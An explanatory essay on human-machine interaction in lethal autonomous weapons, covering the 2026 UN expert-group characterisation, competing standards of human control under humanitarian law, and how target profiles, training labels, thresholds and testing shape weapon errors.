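# Human-machine interaction in lethal autonomous weapons and what expert review should assess

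## What autonomous weapons are and where people come in

A lethal autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator doing so. To engage means to apply force once against one target. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. They predate modern artificial intelligence and do not require it. A weapon with fairly crude electronics qualifies if it performs the last steps of targeting on its own.

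The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is about the simplest example of an autonomous weapon. A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A crew launches the Harpy towards a place where it expects enemy air-defence radars. The aircraft's receiver picks up radar signals, software compares them with stored patterns, and when one matches, the aircraft dives at the source. Nobody picks out that particular radar, but the crew has chosen the area and a target profile, which is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target.

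Ships have carried a similar weapon for over forty years. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US Navy developed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to shoot down incoming missiles at close range. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, he writes. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, the gun searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it hit, without operator input.

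Guns of this kind have caused less worry than newer weapons. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by a Dutch peace organisation, gives some of the reasons. The crew is next to the weapon, can see its surroundings and can switch it off. The target profile (projectiles in the sky) is also simple enough for the crew to know what might set the gun off. Sari adds that the targets have mostly been military by nature, in places with few civilians. The Harpy also has a simple target profile, but it has no crew nearby.

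Software that recommends targets to people but applies no force itself is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), some participants in the UN debate think such software raises much the same concerns and want the talks to cover it.

### The characterisation of September 2026

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, though international and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The chair drafts a report and the parties adopt it by consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so in practice one state can block a text that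 all the others support. In November 2026 most participating governments wanted a treaty mandate, but opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented it (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The group got two more years to draft an instrument whose legal status is undecided.

Two months earlier, on 4 September, the group had agreed on a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. Paragraph 25 of its report applies the term to any weapon, or set of weapons, combined with technological components "operating together" with it. The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Under the sub-paragraphs, a weapon can still qualify if someone has programmed a set of potential targets into it, or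 if its users can also employ it to destroy equipment or injure people. It does not qualify if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read several understandings into the record, which are available in an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that whether paragraph 25 covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose its makers designed it for. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but did not adopt them. Under this reading, a state could not exempt a gun because it bought the gun to shoot down drones, if the gun can also find and fire on a crewed vehicle by itself.

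The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. The term does not cover a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to engage, so a weapon working through such a class stays inside the characterisation. If a commander has found a column of vehicles on a road and sends missiles against it, the missiles fall outside the characterisation, but a munition sent to strike any armoured vehicle in the valley falls inside it.

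The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegations had argued over this wording on 31 August. Bangladesh worried that "specific group of targets" would let a system pick individuals out of a broader category, and preferred "group of specific targets". The chair refused because that order would make every member of the group an individual target and the word "group" superfluous. Ireland worried that a weapon could fall outside the characterisation because of an outdated assessment, since the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. The chair's draft that afternoon added a reference to the moment of engagement to address systems that lie dormant after someone has set their targets.

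Some munitions can either strike a formation that a person has found or search for targets of a given class. The chair's statement also leaves unclear whether such a munition is always a LAWS because it can determine the group of targets itself, or is one only in attacks where it does so.

Sari made other criticisms in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which on Sari's account excluded equipment that helps a weapon but isn't necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. "Operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the part that finds the target may change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word "capable" broadens the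 definition further, since a sensor might count as a component merely because it could supply data for an attack. States might then have to put the sensor through a legal review, in which a state checks whether using a weapon would break international law before adopting it.

The chair had told delegations that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided a term they understood differently. Sari's doubt seems well founded, at least for decision-support software. Australia said in the same debate that the text was not meant to cover systems that merely supply information to a LAWS, and "operating together" supports that reading less clearly than "functionally integrated" did. However, in a working paper submitted before the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the draft characterisation "workable and principled" and warned against narrowing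 it, which suggests it wanted to keep some of the breadth that troubles Sari.

States also joined the consensus for different reasons. Türkiye stated for the record that it saw paragraph 25 as descriptive and the group's work as no basis for a binding treaty, while Ireland spoke of a working characterisation to take into negotiations. Czechia did not want the characterisation to cover air and missile defences automatically. Under the chair's reading, a gun like the Phalanx seems to be covered, since it engages a class of targets and its shells can kill.

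### Human decisions from design to investigation

Even a fully autonomous weapon finds its targets by matching what its sensors detect against a profile that people wrote. Sari argues that, for this reason, neither identification nor selection is ever wholly automated. Human-machine interaction covers every point, from design to investigation, at which people's decisions shape a weapon's behaviour or its output shapes their decisions. It is much broader than the human-machine interface, which is only the displays, controls and software through which a person and the weapon exchange information and commands.

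The people at those points have legal duties. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three main rules on attacks:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at combatants and other military objectives, and at civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
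- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

These obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) puts it. The September report has since replaced that December 2025 draft.

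With a rifle, one person can apply all three rules within a few seconds of firing. With an autonomous weapon, people apply them over a longer period, and lawyers disagree about how much longer. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari argues that the operator cannot fully do this when the weapon searches for any target of a given class, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. Proportionality has the same problem, since it presupposes a verified military target.

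An imaginary munition of the Harpy type shows who decides what, and when (the numbers are illustrative). Years before any war, the engineers designing it decide which frequencies and pulse patterns count as an enemy radar and how close the match must be before the weapon dives. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the weapon will miss fewer radars than with one of 95 per cent but will strike more things that only resemble them. The engineers also decide whether the weapon has a radio link and what it does if the radar goes silent.

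Testing depends on what the test staff think to include. If they leave a civilian airport's weather radar out of the trial signals, the tests will not show how the weapon reacts to it. Lawyers conduct the legal review around the same time. A SIPRI briefing note on the meeting page of the UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which states specify the requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out such reviews. A buyer who forgets to require an abort button may therefore discover the omission late in the process.

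A commander then authorises an attack on one type of radar, within an area of 10 by 20 kilometres and with two hours of flight time. Staff look for airports inside the area and estimate how many civilians live near the likely radar sites. Most of the proportionality judgement takes place at this stage, before anyone has located the radar.

Supervision begins at launch. If the aircraft has a radio link, an operator sees that a signal has matched and can call off the dive. Without a link, there is practically no supervision, a choice the engineers made years earlier. When there is a link, the aircraft also influences the operator, who knows little about the target except what the screen displays. People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias.

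If the munition hits the airport radar after all, investigators will need the settings, the sensor record and a copy of what the operator saw. The cause might be a target pattern that was too loose, a signal missing from the trials, a search box that included the airport, or a warning that the operator dismissed. It could easily be several of these, and an inquiry that looks only at the operator will miss the rest. Engineers can also use the findings, if they receive them.

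### In, on and out of the loop

People often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. A weapon with a human on the loop fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the human is out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation. Sari quotes a related distinction from the US Defense Department. Under it, semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, while autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further intervention once activated.

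The labels are handy but give little information about the quality of control, and some weapons fit more than one. For example, when a pilot fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft and cannot recall it, the pilot is in the loop if the label depends on who picked the target, but out of the loop if it depends on who can still intervene.

The label also does not indicate how much time the person has to intervene. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship's gun under human supervision opens fire when a missile is 1.5 kilometres away, and that the radar first detects the missile at 6 kilometres. The supervisor has 15 seconds to object if the missile travels at 300 metres per second, but only 5 seconds if it travels at 900. The human is on the loop in both cases. In the debate on control that the United Nations transcribed, Singapore said that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully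 in an air-defence system's operation when threats arrive within seconds.

An operator in the loop may do no better if the job is to approve one symbol after another with no independent view of what the symbols stand for. A weapon that nobody can recall may still be under fairly tight control if its users have confined it for twenty minutes to a patch of open sea where they know only one ship fits the profile. The ICRC told the same meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Israel said that people can exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising continuously.

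That argument can go too far, since every weapon has a designer and so some human decision lies behind every strike. In the airport case, people had made decisions at every stage, but none of them had decided to attack an airport. Bangladesh warned that indirect control must not let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". Cameroon had said on 31 August that human design and programming alone do not establish meaningful human control at the moment force is used. Many states and campaigners favour meaningful human control as the standard.

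## Competing standards for how much human control is needed

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It started from the view that almost nobody would accept a machine applying force with no human control, or a person pressing a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without knowing what is going on. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out the second case. The group later listed what such control requires: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and a way to hold people accountable. It wanted this control over each individual attack. In September 2025, 42 states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to the GGE, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

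The ICRC broadly belongs to this camp, although its legal writing refers more often to "context-specific" human judgement. Its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, proposes treaty rules based on this idea. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars, in places without civilians and within limits on time, area and number of strikes. Where feasible, someone would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

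The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, and neither requires a person near the trigger:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the reason for an attack disappears, the system's behaviour has to change.
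- **Tracing.** For any outcome, there must be at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly blame them for what it does.

The munition that hit an airport's weather radar shows how both tracking and tracing can fail. Its commander wanted to blind the enemy's air defences and spare civilian aviation, but the munition responded only to a pulse pattern, so it didn't track those aims. Tracing also fails if the commander never learned how loose a match to that pattern the engineers had allowed, and the engineers didn't know where the munition would fly.

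Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and the philosophers set no threshold for how responsive a weapon must be. Machine learning makes tracing even harder. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that responsibility for opaque systems is spread across designers, operators and policymakers, and doubts that responsible judgement is possible under such delegation without named roles and independent audits.

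### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The United States rejects "control" as the standard. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The fullest defence of this wording is a paper that American diplomats gave the GGE, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018). It argues that the purpose of human-machine interaction is to make machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The failure to avoid is an "unintended engagement", which includes accidental attacks on civilians or friendly forces but can also include a strike on an authorised target if circumstances have changed since the authorisation,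 for instance because of a ceasefire. The directive therefore requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time the commander intended, or else to stop or request input from the operator.

The United States argues in its paper that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, if the job consists of reflexively approving whatever the weapon recommends. Article 36 concluded from a similar example that control has to be meaningful, while the United States concluded that control is the wrong thing to measure. The United States adds that taking control away from people sometimes serves their intentions better. For example, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

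The same reasoning covers weapons that find their own targets, such as some artillery shells, which can sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. On the American view, nobody has delegated a decision to the shell, because the gunners wanted to hit targets of that kind and the sensors make a hit more likely.

This is persuasive as long as the target profile matches what the commander has in mind. But a commander's intention usually contains more than a profile can, such as attacking enemy radars but sparing the airport's, and this gap leads to mistakes. The United States relies on testing, training, clear interfaces and review by senior officials to narrow it. It opposes new international standards for human-machine interaction because it expects technology to make them obsolete quickly. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and its meaning may differ between weapons, theatres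 and even functions of one weapon. An outsider can therefore hardly ever show that a weapon does not meet the standard, and the department that applies the standard also buys the weapons.

The directive is now under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains current.

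Officials' descriptions of the policy do not always match it. In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". If this means that an operator approves each engagement, it contradicts the 2018 paper, which describes a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". The statement is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop. Congress may not settle the matter. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but the Senate bill that NOTUS describes does not define "human judgment".

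### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

The GGE's 2024 and 2025 drafts used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which includes both terms and makes the kind and timing of control depend on the circumstances. A crew defending a ship against missiles might exercise enough control by switching the gun to automatic at the right moment, while a munition over a town might need someone watching throughout.

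The term "context-appropriate" is easy to confuse with the ICRC's "context-specific" judgement, which means that a person has to judge the particular facts of an attack. "Context-appropriate" refers to how much control those facts call for. A commander could be required to judge the facts of every attack even if the amount of control needed varied a great deal.

Some governments combine terms from competing standards. The British defence ministry, as The Cove quotes it, aims for meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which treats appropriate involvement as the means to meaningful control. NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wording probably matters less than whether a standard sets a minimum of human involvement that applies to every weapon, wherever it is used. Supporters of meaningful human control want such a minimum, while the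 United States accepts none beyond the duties commanders already have under IHL. "Context-appropriate" is compatible with both positions, which is presumably part of why diplomats like it.

### Must a person assess each engagement?

Much of the argument about a minimum level of human control is about what existing law requires. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to apply the rules on attacks in international humanitarian law (IHL) to each engagement as it happens, or can apply them beforehand to an operation with defined limits.

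In the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) trace the disagreement to two views of IHL. On one view, IHL regulates effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, IHL also requires humans to do the evaluating. They find that IHL gives no general answer on how much human involvement compliance requires.

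If only effects matter, nobody has to assess each engagement, provided the weapon reliably hits lawful targets and causes no excessive harm. The ICRC rejects this view because some of the legal rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and it argues that only people plan and decide. Machines may do technical tasks, but a person has to determine whether the attack is lawful. The American paper and the ICRC use different slogans, but the paper agrees that the commander must make the legal judgements.

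The next difficulty is what counts as an attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", so every strike by an autonomous weapon has to comply with the rules on attacks. But a munition that strikes four vehicles might be carrying out four attacks or one, and each might begin at activation or when the sensor finds a match. The ICRC argues that each engagement is a separate attack and that all of them begin at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can assess them. It also points to a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine.

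This reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that autonomous weapons can be lawful and then picks the starting point that makes human assessment possible. Someone who thinks a person must assess the actual target just before the strike could accept most of the premises and conclude that these weapons are illegal. The mines protocol supports the ICRC's position better, because in it states accepted a judgement made in advance for a weapon that nobody aims. The ICRC acknowledges that views on the question differ.

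Even the ICRC does not ask for a fresh assessment of every engagement, but its standard is still demanding. Before activation, the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This partly answers Sari's objection that nobody can verify a target before knowing which object it will be. If a commander knows that everything in the area that fits the target profile is an enemy warship, it doesn't matter for distinction which one the weapon hits.

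Whether a commander can know that depends mostly on the type of target. A warship will still be a warship in half an hour, but a civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they use it, and a similar truck may be carrying families out of the area. Whether a person may be attacked can change in seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, whose movements may look to a sensor much like those of a soldier about to shoulder one. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

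The United States describes an attack that is fairly easy to assess in advance. A commander confines an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, all of which is a military objective, so the attack resembles artillery fire at the same ground. This comparison cannot justify sending the weapon over farmland where enemy vehicles might turn up, because there the lawfulness of each strike depends on the object struck.

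Proportionality is harder to judge in advance, since both the harm to civilians and the military advantage depend on where and when the weapon strikes. The ICRC allows commanders to consider the wider operation when the strikes are linked, as when several munitions destroy radars to open a gap in an air-defence system. Without such a link, commanders have to weigh each possible strike separately.

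The duty to call off an unlawful attack is the best legal argument for keeping a person involved after launch. On the ICRC's reading, instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves. An army also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon was autonomous. If the army could use another weapon that lets someone intervene and so reduces the harm to civilians, the law may require it to do so.

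A person can therefore make the assessment beforehand, at least for stable targets in a place without civilians. How long beforehand it can be made is one of the questions that Boulanin and colleagues say states still have to answer.

### Dignity and the number of wrongful deaths

Some people would object to autonomous weapons that kill people even if the weapons complied with all of these rules. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, asked in October 2026 whether we will "let machines target and kill human beings". The UN Secretary-General calls this a "moral red line", according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

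The argument from dignity is roughly that killing someone is so grave that another human being ought at least to consider whether to do it. A weapon that matches sensor data to a profile kills without any such consideration. On this view, that wrongs the person killed, even a combatant whom soldiers could lawfully have shot. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, similarly argues that computers strip people of what distinguishes them because they process pixels and compare them with learned patterns.

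If the argument from dignity is right, much ordinary warfare seems wrong too, since gunners who shell a trench do not consider the individuals in it either. A defender of the argument can reply that somebody has at least decided to fire at that trench at that moment, for reasons to do with the people there. Anti-personnel mines are a closer parallel to autonomous weapons. Most states have banned them, but the ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, so it is weak evidence that states accept the argument from dignity.

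The better-known reply to the dignity objection is that autonomous weapons could kill fewer civilians. The United States argues that if a new technology advances the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Suppose human crews wrongly kill ten civilians in 100 strikes and an autonomous weapon would kill four. Anyone who forbids the weapon on grounds of dignity would then have to justify six more deaths. Those who treat dignity as an absolute limit will accept those deaths, but those who treat it as one consideration among several probably shouldn't.

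The reply needs evidence, however, and the American paper gives no casualty figures. A lower error rate also might not mean fewer deaths. If the weapon is so cheap and quick that an army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, the four deaths become twelve. The case for the weapon also depends on what it is compared with. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location after snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all pointed to it, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the decision, not make it. If people using such software make as few mistakes as an autonomous weapon, the weapon no longer has the advantage of a lower error rate.

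Saving civilians also does nothing for the combatants whom the weapon kills as intended, so in their case the argument from dignity has to be judged without counting the civilians saved. The argument seems to me strongest in that case, and much weaker against a weapon that attacks missiles or empty radar stations.

### One munition, three verdicts

A case with illustrative numbers shows where the standards differ. A brigade releases a loitering munition with a target profile for tanks over a 4 by 5 kilometre valley. A reconnaissance drone detected no civilians there an hour earlier. Jamming prevents a radio link, and the munition disarms itself after 30 minutes.

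All three standards probably permit this attack. It fits the ICRC's rules because tanks are military objectives by nature, the operation is short and bounded, and nobody could feasibly have supervised it. It also meets the American standard if the army has tested the munition, trained the crew and matched the flight time to the commander's intention. Under the context-appropriate standard, judgement before launch looks sufficient because the valley is empty and the flight is short.

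Even so, the staff have to look well beyond the valley, because a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 60 kilometres in the 90 minutes between the drone's survey and the end of the flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is harder to meet, because the munition will still dive if a tank crew stops and surrenders in the twentieth minute, even though the commander no longer has a reason to kill them.

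The verdicts diverge once the target changes:

| Target profile | Meaningful human control, on the ICRC's rules | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Civilian-type trucks that soldiers have requisitioned | Forbidden, even with a radio link | Depends on how sure the commander is that no civilian truck will enter | Probably requires a link, a fresher survey or a shorter flight |
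| Soldiers on foot | Forbidden | Permitted in principle, if the commander can meet the duties under IHL | Unclear until states agree whether there is a floor |

An attack like the one in the last row has already happened. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The ICRC's rules would forbid such an attack no matter who was in the field. Under the American standard, the drones did what their users intended, and the remaining question is what those users knew about who was there, including whether anyone was wounded or trying to surrender.

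## Human choices in design, training data and testing

Autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester, according to the US Department of Defense's guidebook for government test teams, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The crew that launches the weapon can rarely correct mistakes made in design, development or testing. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS would require states to take its prohibitions and requirements into account in design and development as well as in use.

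### Requirements and target profiles

Development starts with a requirement, in which military staff and procurement officials describe what the weapon must do. For an engine or a radio, they can set numbers for a tester to check, but behaviour is harder to specify. The department gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who know little about autonomy may write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool", which is itself an object. They may list things to avoid, but no list covers everything that could turn up. Or they may delete the details as untestable, leaving the designer to guess what they wanted.

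A requirement to attack enemy armoured vehicles and spare civilian ones also leaves out cases such as a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender or an army truck full of refugees. A human gunner would handle these cases without instructions, and the department notes that military planners usually leave many assumptions unstated for that reason. Software has only what people wrote into it or trained it on. The crew operating the weapon years later cannot tell whether its designers considered surrendering tank crews.

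The designers then turn "enemy armoured vehicle" into a target profile. No sensor measures hostility or legal status, so the profile has to use measurable features such as a pulse pattern, the heat of an engine or the outline of a hull. This choice largely determines which mistakes the weapon can make. Many armies build ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers, so a profile based on hull shape and engine heat will match both. A red cross on the ambulance helps only if the weapon has a camera and software that can detect it. A better profile cannot solve the problem of the requisitioned truck, which produces the same sensor readings whether it carries soldiers or families.

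The crew sees little of this. The control screen may offer "armoured vehicle" as an option, but it may not show which features the weapon uses to identify one, or which harmless objects share those features.

### Data and labels

When a target profile comes from machine learning, nobody writes it down, and in practice the people who collect and label the training data define the target. Developers collect images or other sensor recordings, people label what each one shows, and the software adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels.

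Developers often have poor training data. An army has plenty of pictures of its own vehicles but few of the enemy's, and enemies hide their equipment and try to mislead observers. Developers can fill the gaps with simulated scenes, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that these often fail to capture the complexity of real warfare. Labelling requires people who know the vehicles, and the department describes labelling by hand as slow and often inadequate. A labeller might see a blurred truck with something long on its roof, which could be a rocket rail or a ladder. If the only options are "military" and "civilian", the labeller has to pick one, and later users won't know there was any doubt.

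The software may also learn to rely on the wrong feature even when the labels are correct. In the department's example, a self-driving vehicle learns to recognise stop signs by a certain shade of red and then brakes for anything of that colour. Similarly, a recogniser trained on images that mostly show tanks under camouflage nets could learn to rely on the nets and misidentify a farmer's covered tractor as a tank.

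Developers keep some recordings out of training and use them for testing. This shows whether a recogniser has only memorised its training examples, but not whether all the labels share an error. Suppose the labellers mark every man with a rifle as a fighter, and the weapon is used in a region where shepherds carry rifles. If the same people labelled the test recordings, the recogniser gets a high score by repeating their mistake.

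In a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that developers can reduce bias but never eliminate it. It warned that weapons aimed at people would reproduce racism, sexism and ableism with lethal results, and it wants states to ban such weapons partly for this reason. The GGE's December 2025 draft asked states only to prevent and mitigate bias "as much as possible", including in data sets.

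The coalition's argument is stronger for people than for objects. With vehicles, bias may mean that the training data lacked the pick-up trucks common in one region, and testers can discover this by comparing error rates across regions and vehicle types. A weapon that targets fighters has to identify them by features such as clothing, age, sex or movement, and testers often can't measure its error rate because nobody has a reliable record of who the people in the recordings were.

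Even with vehicles, testers need access to the data. The Department of Defense warns them that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share it, or may use their own labels. A buyer who wants to check the labels later should therefore include a right of access to the data in the original contract.

### Thresholds and base rates

A recogniser scores how well each object matches the profile. Engineers normally use test results to set the threshold for a match, although a weapon can also let its crew adjust the threshold. As with the radar-hunting munition, a recogniser with a lower threshold finds more real targets but produces more false alarms.

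How much those false alarms matter depends on how common real targets are (the base rate). For example, a recogniser might detect 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 per cent of civilian ones. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would raise on average 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are military, it would raise on average 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so only about 32 per cent would be right. The recogniser is the same in both cases, but in the second it has 990 civilian vehicles to flag wrongly instead of 500, and only 10 military vehicles to detect.

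In general, if a share *p* of the vehicles is military, and the recogniser detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Engineers can raise it with a stricter threshold. Suppose the stricter setting detects 80 per cent of military vehicles and flags 0.2 per cent of civilian ones:

| Threshold | Correct and false alarms, 500 of 1,000 military | Share right | Correct and false alarms, 10 of 1,000 military | Share right |
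| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 475 and 10 | 98% | 9.5 and 19.8 | 32% |
| Strict | 400 and 1 | 99.8% | 8 and 2 | 80% |

Where half the vehicles are military, the strict threshold misses 75 more of them and avoids nine false alarms. On the mostly civilian road, it misses one or two more and avoids about 18 false alarms. Most people would presumably want the strict setting on the road, but an engineer who sets one threshold for every mission can't know where the weapon will be used. The engineer has in effect decided how many missed targets to accept to avoid misidentifying one civilian vehicle as military, possibly without thinking of it in those terms.

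Even at the strict setting, one in five alarms on the road is false. For 95 per cent of alarms on the road to be correct at the original detection rate, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000. Testers would need to show it thousands of civilian vehicles to establish an error rate that low.

The error rates may also change from place to place. If civilians on the road drive old army trucks and the false alarm rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent, only about 14 per cent of the alarms at the loose setting are right. A test result therefore holds only under the conditions of the test, including the mix of vehicles, the weather and the terrain. The mix can change during a single campaign, for instance when an army withdraws and refugees return along the same road.

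This also matters for interface design, because an operator who sees "95 per cent" beside a symbol may well read this as the chance that the object is military. On the road that chance is 32 per cent, and the weapon cannot calculate it without an estimate of how many military vehicles are in the area.

### Testing the machine and testing the crew

Testers cannot try every situation an autonomous weapon might face. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, bystanders, wildlife, enemy tactics and friendly forces among the things that can vary, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations. Testers choose a sample and extend it with simulations. Software can automatically vary the light, ground and sensor noise, or search for small changes in the scene that flip the weapon's decision. Testers can also cut the data link, feed in invalid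 inputs, or have colleagues play an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. The international lawyer Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

Stop Killer Robots argues that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, but can't reliably test more complex ones. The department nearly concedes this, saying that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the gravest failures are very rare. Its remedy is to continue testing and monitoring after the weapon enters service. That may be reasonable for a weapon that shoots at missiles over the sea, but when a weapon operates among civilians, some failures will be discovered only when it strikes something it shouldn't.

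Analysis on paper can find some problems that trials miss. One method, system-theoretic process analysis, begins with the losses people want to avoid. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including the human operators. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong or late, or lasts too long, and how that could happen. In a 2023 case study that the department describes, a team applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety checks and just before flight tests. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those checks had missed, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. In some cases the procedure for handing control between the human and the software was ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a person in an emergency might have been unsafe.

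A test of the machine alone measures how often its output is right. With operators in the trial, testers can measure what the weapon and its crew do together, which is what matters to anyone near the target. Suppose the recogniser at its loose setting raises about 29 alarms on the mostly civilian road, 20 of them false. If rested operators with a minute for each alarm reject 16 of the false ones and none of the others, about 70 per cent of the approved targets are military. If tired operators with ten seconds reject only four, the figure is about 37 per cent. The machine's score is the same in both cases. (The operators' figures are invented too.)

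The trial also needs a realistic share of false alarms. If half the vehicles in the trial are military, operators can approve every alarm without looking and still be right 98 per cent of the time, so a high score would not show whether they can spot a mistake.

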